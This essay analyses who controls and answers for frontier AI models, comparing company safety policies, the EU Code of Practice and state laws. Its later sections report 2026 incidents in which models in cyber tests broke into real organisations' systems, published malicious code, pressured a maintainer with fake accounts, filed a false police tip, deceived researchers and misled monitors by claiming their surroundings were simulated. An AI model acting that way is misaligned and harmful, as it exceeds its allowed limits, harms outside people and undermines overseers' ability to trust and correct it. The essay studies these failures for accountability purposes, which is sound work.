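Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a "Risk Report" every three to six months. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. They share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving it. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of the directors.

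The order changes if Anthropic defends a decision largely by arguing that competitors' models would create much of the danger anyway. The board and the Trust must then approve the report themselves. A second opinion is sensible here because executives in a commercial race will find that argument attractive. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played "a major role".

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership "can approve or reject" these recommendations, and a committee of the board "provides oversight". Under an appendix, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. The committee has more power than the word "oversight" suggests. Under the terms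 published when the Delaware attorney general approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it.

If a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 the company paused its largest planned training run of one kind and began preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and it released GPT-6 Astra that month. OpenAI wrote the rule and decided both when it applied and when the safeguards were good enough to continue. Those decisions may all have been right, but the framework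 didn't require any outsider to agree with them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, reports that the new version starts tracking some risks earlier and restructures the risk management section. Under version 3.0, Google needed an internal governance body to accept the argument that a dangerous model was safe before it could release the model generally or put it to some large-scale uses inside the company.

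| | Who assesses risk | Who can halt training or release | Who can overrule them | Outside body that can demand an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Internal subject matter experts" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ("ultimate determination") | The board and the Trust, by refusing "explicit approval" when the argument about competitors matters | None in general; in some cases external reviewers can ask questions and publish their views |
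| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group ("expert recommendations") | Leadership ("approve or reject") | The board, whose committee "provides oversight" | None in the framework; outside experts take part if OpenAI invites them |
| Google (roles as of version 3.0) | The company's own evaluators | An internal governance body | No separate body | None; Google DeepMind involves external parties "where required or appropriate" |

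The last column is nearly empty, even though Anthropic presents its governance measures as promoting "internal and external accountability" and OpenAI uses almost the same phrase. Both companies mostly offer outsiders transparency. For example, anyone can read a Risk Report, but readers who find its reasoning weak have no right to a better explanation.

Anthropic has moved further in this direction. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that general commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every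 relevant competitor can make a strong case for safety. Otherwise, it mainly promises to explain its actions.

Anthropic has replaced much of a promise about control with a promise to give an account. The exchange has some merit, because a pledge to pause is of little use if the company would abandon it under pressure, while a candid report gives critics something specific to attack. It would be more useful if Anthropic had to answer to a forum. The external reviewers come closest to being one, because Anthropic expects to answer their follow-up questions and can't stop them from publishing their disagreements, apart from confidential details. But a full review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and omits information that outside researchers would need. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic doesn't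 have to wait for their comments before it acts.

Employees may be a better audience. Anthropic must show each complete report to at least 200 of them, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of test results and recommendations. Employees understand the subject and can embarrass the company by resigning, but this is a limited consequence, and it affects the person who resigns first.

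### Oversight and control of what?

In these documents, the same words refer to different objects, sometimes within a few pages.

| Expression | Where | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| "human oversight of model actions" | OpenAI's framework | People watch a model, with help from other AI |
| "provides oversight of these decisions" | OpenAI's framework | Directors watch executives |
| "oversees the Preparedness Framework" | OpenAI's framework | Senior staff run an internal process |
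| "security controls" | OpenAI's framework | Engineers protect a model from theft and misuse |
| "human control of the AI system itself" | OpenAI's framework | People steer a model or stop it |
| "controls intended to isolate them" | OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* | Engineers confine a model during tests |
| "humanity's control over its own future" | OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* | Everybody decides how the world goes |

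The power to decide on a release doesn't appear in the table because the policies usually call it governance or decision-making. But it is the clearest case of control in Herman's sense, the capacity to start, limit or end something. "AI control" is also the name of a research field that develops technical safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them.

The ambiguity of "oversight" affects what a reader can conclude from an announcement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, promised to expand monitoring of its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. This is oversight of models. It could work perfectly and the board would still learn nothing if nobody passed on the alerts. A board committee could also question executives every week about a model even though no one was recording its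 actions.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. These faults were especially serious because the model's main selling point was to be a better ability to work without human help.

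Control over the release worked well here. Testers saw the problem, and someone with the authority to stop the launch did so before any customer had the model. The company also gave up a product it presumably wanted to sell.

It is less clear who inside OpenAI did what. The *Financial Times* had reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI also hasn't published whether its leadership acted on its own or accepted a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group against release, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision came from the written procedure or from the good judgment of a few people.

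Cancelling a release also doesn't establish control over the model, which still exists and which employees may keep using. Helen Toner, a researcher and former OpenAI board member, has pointed out that people inside a company could misuse an unreleased model or that it could leak to adversaries. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes her suggestion to assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. Someone assessing GPT-6.1 Astra would want to know who could still run the model and what it could access.

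To whom did OpenAI owe an account of the decision? There are several candidates, and most of them fall away:

- The board's safety committee could require reports from the leadership and could have reversed the decision. This is a real forum, but an internal one.
- The public had no claim under the Preparedness Framework, which promises information about "major deployments". A cancelled model is not a deployment.
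- California's law requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model, so it required none here. If OpenAI used the model internally, the state should receive a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.
- The EU's Code of Practice requires a detailed report on a model before it goes on the European market, and GPT-6.1 Astra never did.
- The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI, and could probably ask about the decision. They would have to know what to ask.

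OpenAI explained itself to journalists, but Bovens would call that volunteering information, because the journalists could not have compelled the company to answer or examined the test results.

It is fair to object to penalties on the grounds that nobody should have to justify a decision *not* to release something, and that a burdensome inquiry would teach companies to keep quiet or to launch anyway. These objections are weaker against a confidential report. Pilots in the United States can report near misses to a scheme run by NASA, largely without fear of punishment, and the whole industry learns from the reports. Other AI developers train models by similar methods and would benefit from knowing how this one came to deceive its testers. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after the cancellation, and a regulator would reasonably want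 to know what had changed.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announces that four organisations that study or test AI, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will independently evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessments should let more outsiders see how OpenAI handles safety. An assessor's right to publish could also put pressure on the company, but the power to evaluate a model does not in itself include the power to stop it.

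### Four roles in the EU Code of Practice

The company policies tend to let the people responsible for a risk also judge whether they have managed it well. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which experts completed in July 2025, separates these roles more carefully. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act's mandatory duties for the most capable models.

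The final text assigns four kinds of responsibility. For each, a developer can presume it has met the requirement if it follows the suggested arrangement.

| Role in the Code | Task | Who should normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces severe risks | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research |
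| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and check on their work | An executive who does *not* run research or product development |
| Assurance | Tell the overseers whether the arrangements are adequate | An internal auditor, with outside help as appropriate |

This scheme resembles the "three lines" used in banks, which divide staff into those who take risks, those who monitor the risks and those who audit both groups. Its vocabulary is unusually clear. "Oversight" always means watching the company, never a model. "Ownership" means responsibility in the sense of a duty to do a task, combined with the authority to do it.

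The Code's most useful rule keeps the monitoring role separate from research and product development. When Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer both approves decisions about models and handles complaints that the company has broken its policy. An executive who also led research would fit the Code's ownership role much better than its monitoring role. Anthropic can comply by giving the monitoring to somebody else, and its special channel for complaints about the officer shows that it has considered the conflict. But the policy itself doesn't separate the two roles.

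The Code doesn't explicitly give the oversight committee the power to halt anything. It puts control in a separate commitment to proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if its risks are acceptable. The developer sets the criteria for "acceptable", so this commitment is similar to the company policies. The AI Act itself provides an outside forum, the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, order them to restrict or recall a model, and fine them.

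METR (2025) published a sample policy, based mainly on this chapter, with model wording and blanks for a company to complete. The template saves work, but a company could easily fill in the four job titles without changing who gets their way when staff disagree about a launch date. The auditor in the assurance role is meant to catch this, and can do so by asking for an example of a launch that someone in the third role delayed.

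### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to the Californian law. The main duties in both laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

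| | EU Code and AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | A summary of the safety policy, where needed; full documents go to the Commission's AI Office | The safety policy, and a report with each new model | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
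| Whistleblowers | Protected by EU law; signatories promise not to retaliate | Protects staff who work on these risks | Adds no protection of its own |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to stop a model | The Commission can restrict or recall it | None | None |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a policy on catastrophic risk and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The policy must also cover how the company decides on a release and how it uses internal governance to make sure that staff carry out the policy. In principle, the law supplies the forum and the consequence that the voluntary documents lack.

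However, a company's best-known safety policy may not be the one the law can enforce. Anthropic notes in a footnote to its policy that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". California's attorney general can enforce the compliance document. A promise that appears only in the voluntary one is much harder to enforce, although SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Frontier Governance Framework is therefore the better place to start for finding out what OpenAI must do.

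The million-dollar penalty is also small, at 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the main duties and a much smaller share of what the leading companies earn. A lawsuit would bring bad publicity and force the company to disclose evidence, which may worry it more than the fine. New York adds a permanent office within its financial regulator to receive reports and make rules. That office may become the better forum, because its staff will have a reason to ask the second question.

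Neither state can prevent a launch under these laws. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed it. The ban would have been a form of control, at least on paper. The amended law mostly requires disclosure.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or has broken the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. An engineer in another department who finds the same problem has to rely on California's general employment law. Under their own policies, Anthropic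 and OpenAI accept reports from any member of staff.

"Loss of control" is the weakest phrase in the Californian text, because the Act doesn't define it. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Act's separate definition of catastrophic risk helps a little, since it includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. But it isn't obvious whose control counts when the two want opposite things, for example when a user turns off a safeguard that the developer intended to keep on.

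The injury requirement matters more. Suppose a model leaves its test environment, breaks into another company's servers and copies data, as models did in the summer of 2026. If no one is hurt, this isn't a reportable loss of control. The developer might have to report it under another heading, for models that deceive their developer to get around its safeguards, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each of those conditions. The amended RAISE Act largely adopts California's definitions, so it has the same problem.

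The EU's Code describes loss of control better than California's law does, as the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This matches the engineering meaning of control and doesn't depend on whether anyone has been injured. A regulator could test it by asking a developer to shut a model down and timing the shutdown. California could adopt the same wording and keep the injury requirement for the heaviest penalties.

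### Should a government be able to block training?

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that Congress go well beyond disclosure and regulate frontier AI as the United States regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing and a power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly called for a government power to "block or deter" the release of models with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe.

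By the end of November the proposal had grown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's.
4. Speed limits would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one.
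5. Government and industry would manage the pace of the most advanced work, and the government could block training that it considered too risky.

The first three elements concern who can see what the developer is doing, and the last two concern who can stop it. The important change since June is the move from a power over releases to a power over training. A power over releases comes too late if the danger arises inside the company, for example because a model has broken out of a test or is already designing its successor. The waiting period also gives the evaluators time to find a problem and the government time to act on it. The EU's Article 14 sets no time limit for getting from the finding to the action.

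Anthropic has taken some of these steps without a law. It has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and on the day the essay appeared it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company can end that pause at any time. Amodei opposes a general pause in development, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

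David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes a regulator that ends up serving the companies it regulates. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that look like a burden, because they can afford auditors, lawyers and delays that would ruin a small competitor. Anthropic would also have much influence over technical standards, because few people outside the leading companies know how to test frontier models.

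The suspicion that the plan favors incumbents is reasonable, but it applies to some parts more than others. A waiting period would mostly hold back the company with the strongest model, which in November 2026 was arguably Anthropic, and a rule confined to frontier developers would spare most start-ups. Testing requirements are more open to the objection. If the companies choose and pay their evaluators, and former employees write the standards, an incumbent could shape the test to suit its own methods and make a newcomer's methods look unsafe.

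The opposite danger is that the government would use the power against a company it dislikes. In February it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the dispute over military use. In June, after the government clashed with Anthropic again, Axios observed that the United States already had the power and the willingness to stop a frontier model. Refusing to pass a law therefore wouldn't keep the government out of these decisions, but it might leave them without published criteria.

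A safety test might favour Anthropic, or an agency might block Anthropic's training run in what looks like revenge. Both are problems of accountability, and they call for similar protections. A public body could select the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all large developers. The law could require the agency to publish its reasons for blocking a training run, with secrets removed, and a court could review those reasons within weeks. A smaller developer could then challenge the test, and Anthropic could challenge the order.

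## Incidents of 2026 in which AI tests reached real systems

The power to block a training run is of little use if nobody notices the danger. In 2026, AI models acted on real organisations' systems during tests at Anthropic and at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic learned of some of these actions only months later.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's security tests

Before Anthropic releases a model, it measures how well the model can carry out cyberattacks. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of secret text. Anthropic turns off its usual cyber safeguards for these tests to see what the model can do without them. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises in which the incidents occurred. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between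 the two companies had left the internet open to them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, copying data and deleting records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
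- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The company's first report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), supplies most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
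|---|---|
| January | The Opus 4.6 incident takes place, and Anthropic doesn't notice |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review its old tests and stops all cybersecurity tests the same day |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
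| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, one of which it cannot reach at first |
| 30 July | It publishes its first report |
| August | It finds the January incident while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator |
| 9 September | It publishes the longer assessment |

Anthropic kept transcripts of what the models did, so it could have seen the break-ins, but nobody read the transcripts closely enough at the time. The two organisations it reached in July hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic had the power to stop the tests, as it showed on 23 July. Like the engineer in the bank example, it could act but didn't see the problem. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so someone who checked once a day might have caught a few of them in time to intervene.

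The repository's automatic security system removed the malicious package after about an hour, but by then the fifteen systems had installed it. The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it first appeared, because when Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also thinks that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have helped. The Opus 4.6 case suggests another simple measure, which is to give models a working way to abandon a task and alert a person.

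Such behaviour can be hard to catch afterwards. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another kind, which checks a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's statement that its surroundings were simulated.

### Anthropic's changing explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault was in the test set-up rather than the models' behaviour. It said the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, "arguably reasonably". In September it withdrew much of that explanation, having found that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the setting look more real, Mythos 5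 kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

The control needed depends on whether the fault lies only in the set-up or also in the model. Closing the internet connection fixes a fault in the set-up. A fault in the model could still reappear in another test or a customer's system, although Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use.

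Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public. But for six weeks the only detailed explanation came from Anthropic, which had an interest in the milder version, and no outside body had the standing to reject it. METR is the closest to a forum here. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR can ask questions and judge the answers, but it needs Anthropic's consent to extend the investigation, and the published terms include no penalty for a bad answer. Even so, the January incident came to light because Anthropic was gathering material for METR, so outside scrutiny was already useful even without the power to punish.

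Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in line with a "blameless postmortem culture", in which engineers investigate a failure without looking for a culprit. "Responsibility" here means the task of repairing the tests. Blameless investigation is a sensible way to get honest answers from staff, but it doesn't establish whether Anthropic or Irregular should compensate the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted.

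### The AI Security Institute's own test

Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026) calls AISI, the government's testing body, a "watchdog", but in July 2026 AISI was itself running the system that misbehaved.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to its *Incident Report*, published a week later. It had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs by Mythos 5. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos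 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm.

Unlike in Anthropic's tests, the internet connection was deliberate. AISI had also set the challenge up wrongly, so it had no apparent solution. According to Cyber Daily, AISI believes this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI had not told the models to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

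AISI was therefore relying partly on the training that developers give their models. Anthropic expected evaluators to contain the model, and wrote in July that testing without safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. Each assumption was reasonable alone, but together they left the software maintainer with very little protection.

On the first of the three questions AISI did better than Anthropic, since its own staff noticed the problem while the evaluation was still under way. They noticed it in the network traffic, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account of its own reasoning. AISI was also able to stop the test, and did so an hour after discovering the problem. But that hour leaves out the time between the first harmful act and its discovery. AISI describes the agents' activity as "sustained", and the fake accounts already existed, so stopping the test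 quickly limited further damage but did not prevent the attempt.

AISI's accountability is less clear. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can question it and Parliament can question the ministers. This gives it a real forum to answer to, which is more than Anthropic faces in Britain. But the detailed investigations came from the two organisations with the most at stake. AISI's October study, which Anthropic calls an "independent report", was independent of Anthropic but not of AISI, which had designed the test.

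*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the October study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, also examines the model more than the institute. In simulated replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model wrote that the situation was simulated. The advice is good, but it concerns the model's conduct. A member of Parliament would want to ask about AISI's conduct, specifically who approved the open internet connection and who was watching it.

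AISI has addressed part of this by changing its methods. It no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes extensive work on security, isolation and monitoring. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Burnham has offered AISI's evaluations to companies, so an outside inspection of these changes would be worthwhile before many companies accept.

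### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form but left the name and contact fields blank. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes part of what the model wrote: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

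The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The White House has said Anthropic discovered a group of such incidents in late September. If the tip was among them, Anthropic took about ten weeks to find it and another week or two to report it.

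The police complained that Anthropic took months to inform them, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). The complaint is fair, but slow detection and slow reporting need different remedies. A rule about whom to call and by when would speed up reporting, though it would have saved at most two weeks in this case. Faster detection requires a person or program to check what models send to outside websites.

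Neither would have stopped the tip, because submitting a form takes only a moment. Anthropic could have prevented it by using copies of web pages or by blocking the model from submitting forms. The only barrier was a spam filter that somebody else had installed for other reasons. If the filter had failed, detectives might have spent days looking for a person the model had made up, or questioned a real person who happened to fit the description.

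Police officials later met Anthropic's representatives, as Rosenberg reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The officials could ask questions and comment on the answers, but it is less clear what they could have done next. Laws against false police reports generally punish people who know the report is false, and there is no sign that any employee knew of this one when the model sent it.

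The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In others, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or got around a fee or access token that protected data. Anthropic judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

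KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since halted live internet access for its internal evaluations, is improving its monitoring and plans more frequent reports. The halt is the most useful of these changes because it takes effect before an incident occurs. After the summer's break-ins, the company had already paused some training and moved staff to security work, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs. Anthropic wrote those criteria and can restore internet access when it sees fit.

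### "Not optional"

The main regulatory response came from the White House. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that in August officials and companies were working on safety measures in confidence, while lawmakers attacked the government's approach as "ad-hoc". The tone changed on 9 October, when the Super Intelligence Force, the president's new AI task force, called Anthropic's incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" in a statement reproduced in Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026). The incidents included twenty visa applications that a model had submitted through the State Department's public form, none of which the department processed.

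The statement demands that AI companies disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement. It says this "notification and remediation process is not optional". It also tells Anthropic to offer help to the affected organisations and "any harmed Americans".

Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) describes the order as a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over AI companies. The order supplies some of what the earlier disclosures lacked, since a body now expects an account and has said publicly that the last one was inadequate. But Curi and colleagues point out that the statement doesn't explain how the government would enforce the order or what penalty a silent company would face.

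Two other gaps could cause trouble sooner. First, the statement doesn't define an incident. Anthropic's October report includes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for reading web pages, and a company could reasonably wonder whether it must report each one to the government. Second, the legal basis is thin. The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies and to a "national security obligation", but cites no statute. Yet the White House says the duty covers every AI company, including those that presumably didn't sign the memorandum.

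A penalty could still come from an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and whose head co-chairs the task force. Until an agency uses such a power, the order is best read as a strong request from a customer and regulator that few AI companies would want to annoy. California's law would have been a weak substitute because of its injury requirement.

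### Does disclosure show that the system works?

Anthropic has a serious case in its favour. OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look for incidents that the victims had not detected, which is how a healthy industry should behave. Anthropic told the victims within days of finding the first three incidents and published the results. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. According to its own tests, the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in the first three. If a government calls every such admission "fraudulent", companies may also search less carefully.

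This case is strongest as evidence of honesty and weaker as evidence of control, because the disclosures describe what Anthropic found after the event. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. The search also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, although Anthropic's tests had shown that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. The result may still be right, but it would help if METR checked a sample by other means.

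Low impact is also a poor measure, because much of it was due to luck. A repository's security system removed the package, a spam filter caught the tip, and the research model stopped in the original run but continued in most reruns. None of these was a safeguard that Anthropic had put in place for the purpose. Anthropic also decides what counts as minimal impact, and the Philadelphia police, who deal with the families of murder victims, evidently judged the same facts differently.

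Disclosure also does not settle what anyone is owed. Anthropic chose what to publish, when, and in how much detail, and it decided when the organisations whose systems its models entered would learn about it. A modest rule would improve on this without punishing openness. Companies would have to tell the people affected within a fixed number of days of discovering an incident, and would face a heavier penalty for hiding an incident than for having one. The rule would not shorten the ten weeks before discovery, so companies would also have to monitor any test that can reach the internet while it is running.

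## Automated driving and banking: laws that name who answers

In Anthropic's tests, nobody was watching when the models reached real systems. Uber did pay people to watch its self-driving cars during tests on public roads in Arizona, but one of the cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The person watching pleaded guilty to a crime, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Britain has since passed a law that sets out in advance who answers for a self-driving car. Its banking rules have similarly assigned responsibility to named executives since 2016.

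### The Tempe crash

A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

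| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
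| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out where she was going. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software would not brake hard to soften the impact.

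Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg, but Uber's set-up turned it off whenever the experimental software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

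The NTSB nevertheless gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash.

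It also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Their few checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones in less than a year, so Uber had reason to expect more violations. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand and had received an award for her performance.

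The investigators use "oversight" for three relationships. Vasquez was overseeing the software, Uber was meant to oversee Vasquez, and Arizona was meant to oversee Uber's testing. Only Vasquez could have stopped the car in time. Uber's managers could have made the crash much less likely, but only weeks or months beforehand.

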